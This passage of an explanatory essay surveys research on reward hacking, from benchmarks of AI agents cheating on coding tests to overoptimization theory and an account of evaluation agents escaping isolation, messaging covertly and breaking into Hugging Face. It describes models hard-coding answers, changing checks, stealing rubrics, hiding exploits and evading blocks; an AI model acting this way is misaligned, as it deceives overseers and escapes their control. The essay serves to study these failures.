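| Verified steps | 4.4% |
| Fewer files | 4.1% |
| Protected, stricter grader | 3.8% |
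| All four | 0.8% |

Removing files best isolates the effect of richness, because the other changes also make the checks stricter. On its own, it prevented more than a third of the hacks. If each of the four changes had reduced the hack rate by the same proportion in combination as it did alone, the rate would have fallen to about 1.3 per cent. It fell to 0.8 per cent. Perhaps some models that lost one shortcut had switched to another, and could no longer do so when Thaman closed them all, but the difference is too small to tell.

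A lower hack rate doesn't mean the models had become more honest. A model can't copy answers from a folder that no longer exists, but it might copy them again if the folder came back. Thaman also expects such measures to help less as models find subtler exploits. His agents had no internet access, unlike many agents in ordinary use.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit environments lead to less reward hacking. But it also reports that agents often escalate when an exploit is blocked. For example, when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

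### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, a model had to turn a flaw in a program into a working attack. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as highly isolated. Its only network access was to an internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI had left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

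From 8 July, the agents also used the package service to exchange messages, and then used a previously unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed the incident two days later.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, even though they recognized it was outside their assigned tasks.

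The two accounts differ on the motive. In its first statement, OpenAI said the models were after the test solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. By its account, the agents could already produce the expected answers but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not added such a check, so a much simpler cheat would have passed. METR's conclusions about motive are less certain than the basic events, because its investigators had to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

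The incident closely resembles Krakovna and colleagues' traffic example from six years earlier. OpenAI's isolation depended on the package service being used only as intended, which would have kept the environment quite small. Instead, the environment included hundreds of other agents, OpenAI's research network, the internet and another company's servers, although nobody had changed the task.

Closing a route had not been enough either. According to OpenAI's technical report, an outage in early July led the company to discover that agents had taken control of the package service. It took the affected system offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, the agents found a new way to exchange messages. Thaman's changes worked well in a small environment where he knew most of the shortcuts, but OpenAI was trying to close routes in a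 system with flaws that even its maker didn't know about.

But richness doesn't explain everything. METR reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share of them used the message board. Many of those that did had tasks that were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with no honest way to succeed had the most reason to look for the routes the environment offered, which fits the earlier evidence that models cheat more when honest work is hard.

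OpenAI also later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. Both differed from the original test, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the instructions and how much from the software.

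## Optimizer strength: what more search, training and capability do

A rich environment may offer many ways to earn a score, but a system still has to find them. Stronger systems seem likely to find more, and a system can be stronger in three senses. It can search harder, trying more candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. It can be trained more towards the score, which changes which candidates it tends to produce. Or it can be more capable in general. More search and more training both make a system look more thoroughly for high scores, whereas general capability also makes it better at the job its designers intended.

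### Three kinds of strength

The effect of more search is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a language model writes candidate programs, and one in 1,000 is an exploit that scores higher than any honest program. *Best-of-n* sampling draws *n* candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it keeps an exploit whenever it draws at least one. The probability of that is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for 10 candidates and 63 per cent for 1,000.

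More search also finds better honest programs. Suppose their quality follows a bell curve, the score ranks them correctly, and an exploit's true quality is no higher than that of an average honest program. The table gives quality in standard deviations above that average.

| Candidates | Chance of keeping an exploit | Quality of best honest program | Average quality of the program kept |
|---|---|---|---|
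| 10 | 1% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

Trying 100 candidates is better than trying 10, but trying 10,000 is no better than picking a program at random.

A wrong score doesn't always lead to this. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every candidate, it still ranks them correctly, so more search does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour bad candidates. In Wahi's example of search over prompts instead of answers, an AI judge accepted 23.1 per cent of a system's explanations before the prompt was revised and 80.0 per cent afterwards. The new prompt used vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

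Unlike search, training makes exploits more common in a system's ordinary output. If each round of training doubled the odds of an exploit, ten rounds would raise its frequency from 1 in 1,000 attempts to about 1 in 2, even without any search. Training can only reinforce what the system has tried, so a robot arm must explore to learn to stack bricks, and that exploration can also lead it to an exploit.

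Greater general capability could make a model more or less likely to exploit a flawed task specification. A model that programs better is more likely to find a hidden file of answers, but has less need of it.

### A theorem about incomplete scores

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that, under certain conditions, optimizing an incomplete score for long enough always does harm. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot tries to raise a score that counts only some of them. The attributes draw on the same limited resources, so eventually the robot can get more of one only by giving up some of another.

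Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of all four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and screen space. The designers measure only revenue and engagement. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and community well-being is extremely hard.

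Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two attributes start at 7 each, which uses up the whole 100. The system then raises revenue and engagement equally.

| Each measured attribute | Each unmeasured attribute | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, because revenue and engagement were too low. The true value peaks at 20, then falls below where it started while the proxy keeps rising.

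Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmeasured attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

The second theorem is that fully optimizing the proxy will leave the person at or below any given level of value, however low, if an unmeasured attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when the possible states that reach any given level of value form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). Roughly, this means that no possible gain can make up for an unlimited loss of something else. The condition fails if the robot can always trade one unit of one attribute for one unit of another, because the total then stays the same however much it trades.

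In the example, the loss is small because no attribute can fall below zero. Many everyday tasks have a similar limit. A desk, for example, can only get so untidy. The theorem also assumes that the robot optimizes the proxy completely and that the proxy never changes. Designers who stopped the recommendation system halfway would get the full 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who keeps updating the proxy can benefit from the robot.

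The proof doesn't require the robot to be clever. A slow, simple optimizer would reach the same outcome if it kept going, so the theorem is about how far optimization goes, not general capability.

### Larger networks with faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the idea in four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards and trained neural networks of different sizes on each, with the largest 100 to 10,000 times the size of the smallest. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks got larger, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

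One of the sudden falls happened where cars join a motorway from a slip road. The network controlled some of the cars, and the aim was to keep journeys short, but the faulty reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, but larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and left them there.

A calculation shows why this scored well. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 25 metres per second while one waits to join. The average speed of all 21 cars is 20 × 25 ÷ 21, or about 23.8. If the waiting car merges and all the cars then travel at 22, the average falls to 22. The score is therefore higher if the car never merges and its passengers never arrive.

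The epidemic result is more debatable. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did worse on the true reward because that reward also counted the political damage from imposing restrictions before people could see much illness. Someone who cared less about political damage would say the larger network did better.

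Besides network size, Pan and colleagues varied training length and how finely the agent could control its actions. On one Riverraid reward, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulation, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the faulty reward stayed about the same. But four of the nine faulty rewards did no harm as networks grew. One of these rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting, and larger networks also earned more points in the real game because they flew past more checkpoints.

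These networks learned everything they knew from the faulty reward, so a larger one was mainly better at pursuing it. Size may have a different effect on language models, which have already learned a lot before they are trained on a reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that already understood text and images, and the larger ones exploited a faulty reward less.

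### How far a learned reward can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model can be optimized against a learned reward before further optimization does harm. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. It labeled the better answer in each of up to 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against a smaller model and scored them with the gold one.

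The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to the gold score. They measured the amount of optimization by KL divergence, a standard measure of how different the model's answers have become from those it gave originally. If *d* is the square root of this divergence, the gold score is approximately

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and

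*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

Here α sets how much optimization helps at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors undo the gain. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the curve peaks at *d* = 2, or the best of about 150 answers. The gain returns to zero at *d* = 4, or the best of about 24 million answers.

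Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also led to better gold scores.

Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mostly because optimization produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn that longer is better at any length. The optimized model then writes answers so long that extra length no longer improves them.

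They also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers before optimization and gained less from it. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between the two scores was also similar. The more capable model therefore did not exploit the reward model more under the same pressure. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, so the curves may not hold for stronger ones.

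Later work confirmed the rise and fall but left the exact curve less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula accurately described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, but a quadratic in *d*, the same shape as the best-of-*n* formula, fitted about equally well.

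Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve. If *K* is the allowed divergence and *M* the number of comparisons, the improvement in true quality is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of *K* and ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

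where σ is the spread in quality and *p* is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question. When *K* is the smaller, more optimization can help. Once *K* is the larger, more optimization cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify better answers.

The limit rises very slowly with data. If it is proportional to √(ln *M*), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested this range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people and choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The square-root formula fitted the best results very closely (R² = 0.992), but ln *M* fitted almost as well (0.990). The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a language model, so it is not yet known how well the formula describes reinforcement learning.

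### Longer searches by coding agents

Coding agents also search, by writing a program, running the tests and trying again. Zhao and colleagues used SpecBench, the benchmark of 30 programs with visible and held-out tests, to check whether longer searches closed the gap between scores on the two sets of tests. If the early programs were merely unfinished, more attempts should have narrowed the gap.

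The typical gap persisted as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. Zhao and colleagues explain that more attempts produce both more real improvements and more programs that fit only the visible tests. Selecting by the visible score alone can't separate the two, which is why one search kept the table of stored answers instead of the real C compiler, although the compiler passed 43 per cent of the held-out tests.

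The agent's search method had a less consistent effect. Zhao and colleagues compared three methods: branching out from the best program so far, repeatedly revising the latest version, and revising in sequence while remembering the best version. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three. Branching gave the best held-out score with OpenAI's Codex, but the largest gap with the open-source agent OpenCode.

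Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating more directly in *ImpossibleBench*. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. A program that follows the description must fail, so they counted every pass as cheating. Some tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of problems in real software. On one version of these, letting models submit several times and see which tests had failed raised the average cheating rate from 33 to 38 per cent. It also raised the pass rate on the original tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

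This increase may not be due to search alone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail, so the feedback may have changed what the models tried as well as how many attempts they made.

### Reinforcement learning and cheating

The most striking evidence on training comes from two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and the same initial training on text. V3's later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman measured a hack rate of 0.6 per cent for V3 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero cheated far more than V3 in all four kinds of task.

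Greater capability can hardly explain this, because the two models did about equally well, with V3 completing 77.8 per cent of tasks and R1-Zero 81.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning may not be the whole explanation either. All of the models' later training differed, as Thaman acknowledges, and the examples of good answers V3 was trained on may have taught it not to cheat.

Models from other companies show a similar pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a hack rate of 0.9 per cent, while its four reasoning models, which had much more reinforcement learning, ranged from 6.8 to 11.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6 per cent. Thaman also counts Anthropic as an example, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in 3.9 per cent of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. This is weaker evidence, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the older model and Anthropic might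 simply have got better at preventing cheating.

Rogero describes another experiment, in which OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research tested o3 on cases where human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. The model strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and increasingly so as training went on.

Yao and colleagues could study the effect more closely because they controlled the training. Their models received an image and a question, and were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse dangerous ones. One reward depended only on the form of the response and strongly favoured refusing. As training raised this reward, a 2-billion-parameter model's answers got worse, and a much larger model classed 42.6 per cent of them as reward hacking.

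To check whether the model had already given these bad answers before training, Yao and colleagues looked at the cases where training had raised the reward. Hacking was even more common among these cases than among all the answers, which suggests that training created new failures.

The reward and the training method also affected the hack rate. When Yao and colleagues used a reward that also compared each response with a reference answer, the same 2-billion-parameter model had a hack rate of only 25.5 per cent. In a more extreme test, they gave 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and took away 1 point for anything else. Hack rates were 67 to 68 per cent with the training method RLOO and 48 to 53 per cent with another method, GRPO. They think GRPO dilutes extreme rewards, which slows the discovery of exploits.

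### Do more capable models cheat more?

In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the best of the eight models at the original tasks, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of altered SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of another. Some of its methods took considerable skill. When two tests required the same value to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, and both tests passed. The main exception was among Anthropic's models, where the newer and more capable Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

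Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in SpecBench. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam they used as a rough measure of capability, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out tests, though even the strongest models still had a gap.

This result reflects competence more than cheating. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100 per cent minus the held-out score. That the gap shrinks with capability therefore means almost the same thing as that better programmers' programs pass more held-out tests. Deliberate exploits were too rare to explain much of the trend.

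Yao and colleagues' evidence is harder to dismiss because the larger models exploited a faulty reward less. With the reward that favoured refusal, the hack rate fell from 42.6 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 33.2 at 4 billion, 19.1 at 8 billion and 18.3 at 32 billion. With the better reward, it fell from 25.5 per cent in the smallest model to 11.9 in the largest. But even at 32 billion parameters, 54.9 per cent of answers under the reward that favoured refusal were worse than those the model gave before reinforcement learning. In the more extreme test, RLOO's hack rate didn't fall between 2 and 8 billion parameters.

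The larger models may have been better at the intended task, or the same training may have changed them less. Gao and colleagues had noticed that their larger model's answers changed less over the same number of training steps. If this also happened in Yao and colleagues' experiments, part of the apparent benefit of capability came from weaker training pressure.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave models 154 hard programming puzzles in a folder that also contained the tests and their answers. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the newer and more capable ones cheated less. Across all developers, cheating showed no significant trend over time.

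More recent reports are also mixed. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more on coding tests, except for OpenAI's GPT models. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. Although the trend in the frequency of exploits is unclear, Rogero finds a clear trend towards more sophisticated ones.

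### How much the three meanings explain

Whether a task can be done honestly explains much of the conflict. Suppose a weak model has a 3 in 10 chance of solving a task honestly and a 5 in 10 chance of making a shortcut work, while a strong model's chances are 9 in 10 and 8 in 10. If each takes the route more likely to succeed, the weak model cheats and the strong one doesn't. If the honest solution is impossible, both models cheat, and the strong one succeeds more often, 8 times in 10 compared with 5 for the weak one.

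The first case resembles *SpecBench* and the second *ImpossibleBench*, where being a better programmer can't help a model pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* also found more cheating when the original task was easy, whereas other experiments found more on hard tasks. The results differ because, when no model can pass honestly, an easy task mainly makes it easier to understand the software well enough to cheat.

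*EvilGenie* includes both cases. Nine of its puzzles had tests that were wrong or rejected some correct answers. Codex, running GPT-5, hard-coded expected answers in 4 of those 9 puzzles but in only 1 of the other 145. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so in 3 of the 9 and 3 of the 145. Each agent had the same model, training and time limit for both groups of puzzles, so none of the three kinds of strength can explain the difference. The difference is large, although the first group has only nine puzzles.

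The DeepSeek comparison also fits, since the models differ in training but have similar capability. OpenAI's newer reasoning models probably had both more reinforcement learning and more capability than GPT-4o, and these may have opposite effects, so a simple comparison of old and new models can go either way.

Capability and training don't explain all the differences in cheating. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both had extensive training and completed 88.5 and 87.9 per cent of Thaman's tasks, but on the standard versions Opus 4.5 never cheated, while o3 had a hack rate of 11.8 per cent. Newer Claude models also cheated less than older ones in *ImpossibleBench*, where no honest solution could pass, so a greater ability to do honest work can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that developers differ in what they reward and penalize. Yao and colleagues showed how much this can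 matter when they used two different rewards with the same model and training method.

Hack rates may also be falling partly because the puzzles in *EvilGenie* stay the same while models improve, so each new model finds more of them easy. Gabor and colleagues can't rule out that cheating has only moved to harder tasks. This is plausible, because Opus 4.5 did cheat in 1.2 per cent of attempts on the hard versions of Thaman's tasks. A fairer comparison would give each model tasks that it can solve honestly about half the time. If hack rates still fell from one generation to the next, easier tasks could not be the reason.

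Instructions can matter more than optimizer strength. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 contest puzzles altered so that no solution could both follow the description and pass all the tests. GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time when told to do both, but only 1 per cent of the time when told to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the description. The same change reduced o3's rate from above 85 per cent to 33 per cent. In real software, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66 to 54 per cent.

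## Systems that infer what was meant

People who receive a short request fill in most of its unstated conditions. If an AI system could do the same, nobody would have to write out the whole goal, and the failures of written rewards and tests might no longer occur. The system could learn what people want from their judgements of its behaviour, or it might already have learned this from the text in its training data.

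### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most people would recognize a backflip, but few could write a formula that rewards one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and players of Atari video games on human judgements alone. Their method repeats three steps:

1. The agent acts, and training adjusts it to earn more of a predicted reward, which comes from a separate neural network.
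2. Software takes pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each 1 to 2 seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. The separate network adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

The third step needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip, the probability that the person prefers the first clip is

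exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂)).

A clip worth 1 point more than the other should therefore win 73 per cent of the time, and one worth 3 points more should win 95 per cent. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 1 answer in 10 was random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the choice is.

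On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons trained agents nearly as well as the tasks' own reward functions did. One robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the agents made substantial progress on most of them but never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

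In the driving game Enduro, an agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained with the same algorithm on the real score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learns little from the score. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, so their comparisons acted as a shaping reward without anyone having to design one.

A learned reward is still a proxy, however. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some agents in Pong, a simple tennis game, learned to avoid losing points but not to win any. They repeated the same moves in extremely long rallies. The reward learned from the early clips captured only part of the real one. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps, because people then see these rallies and can choose clips in which the agent scores.

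In another well-known case, recounted by Rogero, a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball while a human observer judged its attempts. The claw hovered in front of the ball, and the observer took this for a successful grab. That judgement was reasonable from the observer's angle, and more comparisons from the same angle would only have reinforced the behaviour. A second camera might have exposed it. Language models can also be rewarded for output that only looks right. Someone who compares two summaries of a report without reading the report can tell which is better written, but not which is accurate.

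Learning a reward from people's comparisons spares designers from writing it, but the reward then depends on what people can see and on how well a network generalizes from their choices. In experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true quality falls when a language model optimizes such a reward too far.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

By 2023, people could tell OpenAI's GPT-4 what they wanted in ordinary English, and it usually did roughly that. Some readers concluded that Yudkowsky had been wrong about wishes. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) makes a more careful case against Yudkowsky and two of his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

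Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people and always thought it would be hard to make an AI care about human values. He argues about a separate problem, which he calls value specification. Designers have solved it if they have a function that judges how good any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person would. A system that understands human values is not enough to give them this function, because it might lie or stay silent when they ask.

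MIRI's staff did describe this problem as hard. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he listed was that the broom's objective left out other things Mickey cared about.

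Barnett thinks GPT-4 shows that this difficulty is smaller than MIRI believed. GPT-4 answers most ethical questions sensibly and openly, and it generally does what people intend, even when their literal words would allow something else. Developers could soon ask a later model whether an outcome is good and use the answer as their function. They would still have to make a powerful system maximize that function. But MIRI had presented both specifying the function and getting a system to maximize it as hard, so Barnett concludes that MIRI should now be more optimistic.

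He also defends human-level performance as the standard. Yudkowsky wrote that the wish in the burning building story would have to contain all the judgements the son would make, and the son is an ordinary person.

A year later, Barnett gave a version he considered clearer. Around 2015, people who worried about AI often imagined that a general system would receive a slightly wrong goal and pursue it to its logical extreme. Someone might ask for as many paperclips as possible, and the system would destroy the environment to make them. Barnett thinks this fear describes language models badly, because they usually follow instructions as the user meant them.

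### Replies from Yudkowsky, Bensinger and Soares

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what a system prefers, since a system can predict something without preferring it. The hidden complexity of wishes makes shaping preferences harder, in his view, because even one bit of information would be difficult to put into a system's preferences reliably, and human values contain far more than one bit.

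Yudkowsky compares better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine might need good bearings, but it is impossible for other reasons. Barnett replied that he had not made the claim Yudkowsky was answering. That seems fair, since Barnett had said explicitly that MIRI did not expect superintelligent machines to misunderstand people.

Bensinger's reply addresses the issue more directly. Another commenter had summarized Barnett's view as the idea that a very short program now captures human values, because it only has to call GPT and ask what is good. Bensinger answered that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever picked up. That person would know a good deal about right and wrong, but nobody thinks the program would make AI safe. He conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language skills so early, but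 asked exactly how those skills would help anyone aim a superintelligent system at a chosen goal.

One commenter objected that a person on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow its reasoning directly. Another suggested making systems think in ordinary text that people can read. Bensinger agreed such ideas were worth exploring but did not think they solved a major part of the problem.

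Soares disputed that GPT-4 had shown the ability that matters. GPT-4 may know that you should call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but he argued that the hard part is finding concepts that stay good when a very powerful optimizer pursues them, which ordinary people can't do directly either. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1991 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect it to come up with the idea of having the machines pursue what people would want after careful reflection. He thinks this indirect approach is probably right, but that the larger problem is getting a system to pursue any chosen goal at all.

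His objection to the human standard has some experimental support. The reward models in Gao and colleagues' work also judged ordinary answers fairly well but failed under heavy optimization. A language model that judges nearly every plan correctly could fail the same way if a system searched a million plans for the highest rating, since the search would probably find the model's rare mistakes. So Barnett's function would be good enough for most everyday requests, which involve little search, but could fail in the cases that worry Soares.

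### Does understanding make caring more likely?

If a model understands what people want, it might also be easier to train it to want that. One commenter on Barnett's post doubted this, because a model that understands the world better can also represent wrong goals more easily. Suppose each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training produces it. If "what the user wants" takes 40 bits and "what the grader rewards" takes 30, the second is about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely. A more capable model might need only 20 and 10 bits, but the ratio would be the same.

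Joe Carlsmith gives a reason for more optimism in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*. Current models need to understand human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early. He accepts that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them, but thinks early understanding makes the concepts more likely to shape its motives. By contrast, natural selection could not directly make people want to spread their genes, and people ended up wanting many other things instead.

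Barnett answers in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* that the simplest explanation of good behaviour is usually right. He writes that GPT-4 might only predict human morality without caring about it, but he finds it more plausible that its training generalized well, as one might expect from a person. He adds that this doesn't prove smarter systems will be easy to align.

Vojta Kovařík, another commenter, thinks current models do care about people's preferences. He asks whether powerful systems would do so robustly, meaning without interference from other aims, in new situations, and under much more optimization. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) without relying on separate filters. People can test parts of this version of the dispute, for example by giving a model an instruction it plainly understands,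 offering it a higher score for ignoring the instruction, and seeing what it does.

### Telling a model not to cheat

METR ran a test of this kind in June 2025. It measured reward hacking on a task with the original prompt and with four alternatives that warned against cheating or shortcuts. Rogero reproduces the results.

| What the prompt added | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
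| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The script will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 runs of each prompt. If that was the number, a rate of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so neither the rise to 95 nor the fall to 70 is strong evidence of an effect on its own. But none of the additions came close to stopping the cheating, not even the last, which explained that a real solution mattered because researchers would use the model's techniques to speed up their own experiments.

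These figures don't show whether the model knew it was cheating or thought its method was what the designer intended. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training, and some of it strongly suggests that they knew. One model whose program kept running out of time decided to report success immediately whenever the input was empty, and concluded "Let's hack." Another considered making a function worthless and changing the check so that it always passed. Rogero also reports that models sometimes refer in their reasoning to an instruction not to cheat and still ignore it.

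Other cases are less clear. In Thaman's benchmark, 72 per cent of hacks came with a written rationale, and Thaman thinks models often treat an exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some models may therefore know the rule but misjudge whether it applies, which is closer to a failure of understanding.

Written reasoning may also become less useful for telling these explanations apart. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

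METR's results seem to conflict with Zhong and colleagues' experiments, where changing the instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest puzzles. The models and tasks differed, but so did the instructions. Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 stop and explain the problem instead of passing. METR's additions ruled out cheating but offered no alternative if the model couldn't get a good result honestly. It would be easy to test whether this matters by telling the model in METR's prompts that it may give up. Permission is unlikely to be enough in every setting, since stricter instructions helped much less with real software than with contest puzzles. Stating the goal was likewise only a partial remedy in Çağatan and Zhao's boat race.

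Reports from 2026 show that newer models still cheat, though the reports mostly measure how often this happens, not whether a warning helps. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a software test, and tried to steal the grading rubric by elaborate methods. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. These methods are more complicated than anything the boat in CoastRunners did, and they require a fairly good understanding of how people grade the work.

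One of Rogero's examples shows why intent can still be hard to judge. The software company Cursor used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the successful solutions as known fixes that Claude had found instead of working out. An examiner would call this cheating, but a customer with a broken program would probably be delighted with an existing fix. Both can make the request in the same words, so a model has to infer which kind of person it is working for.

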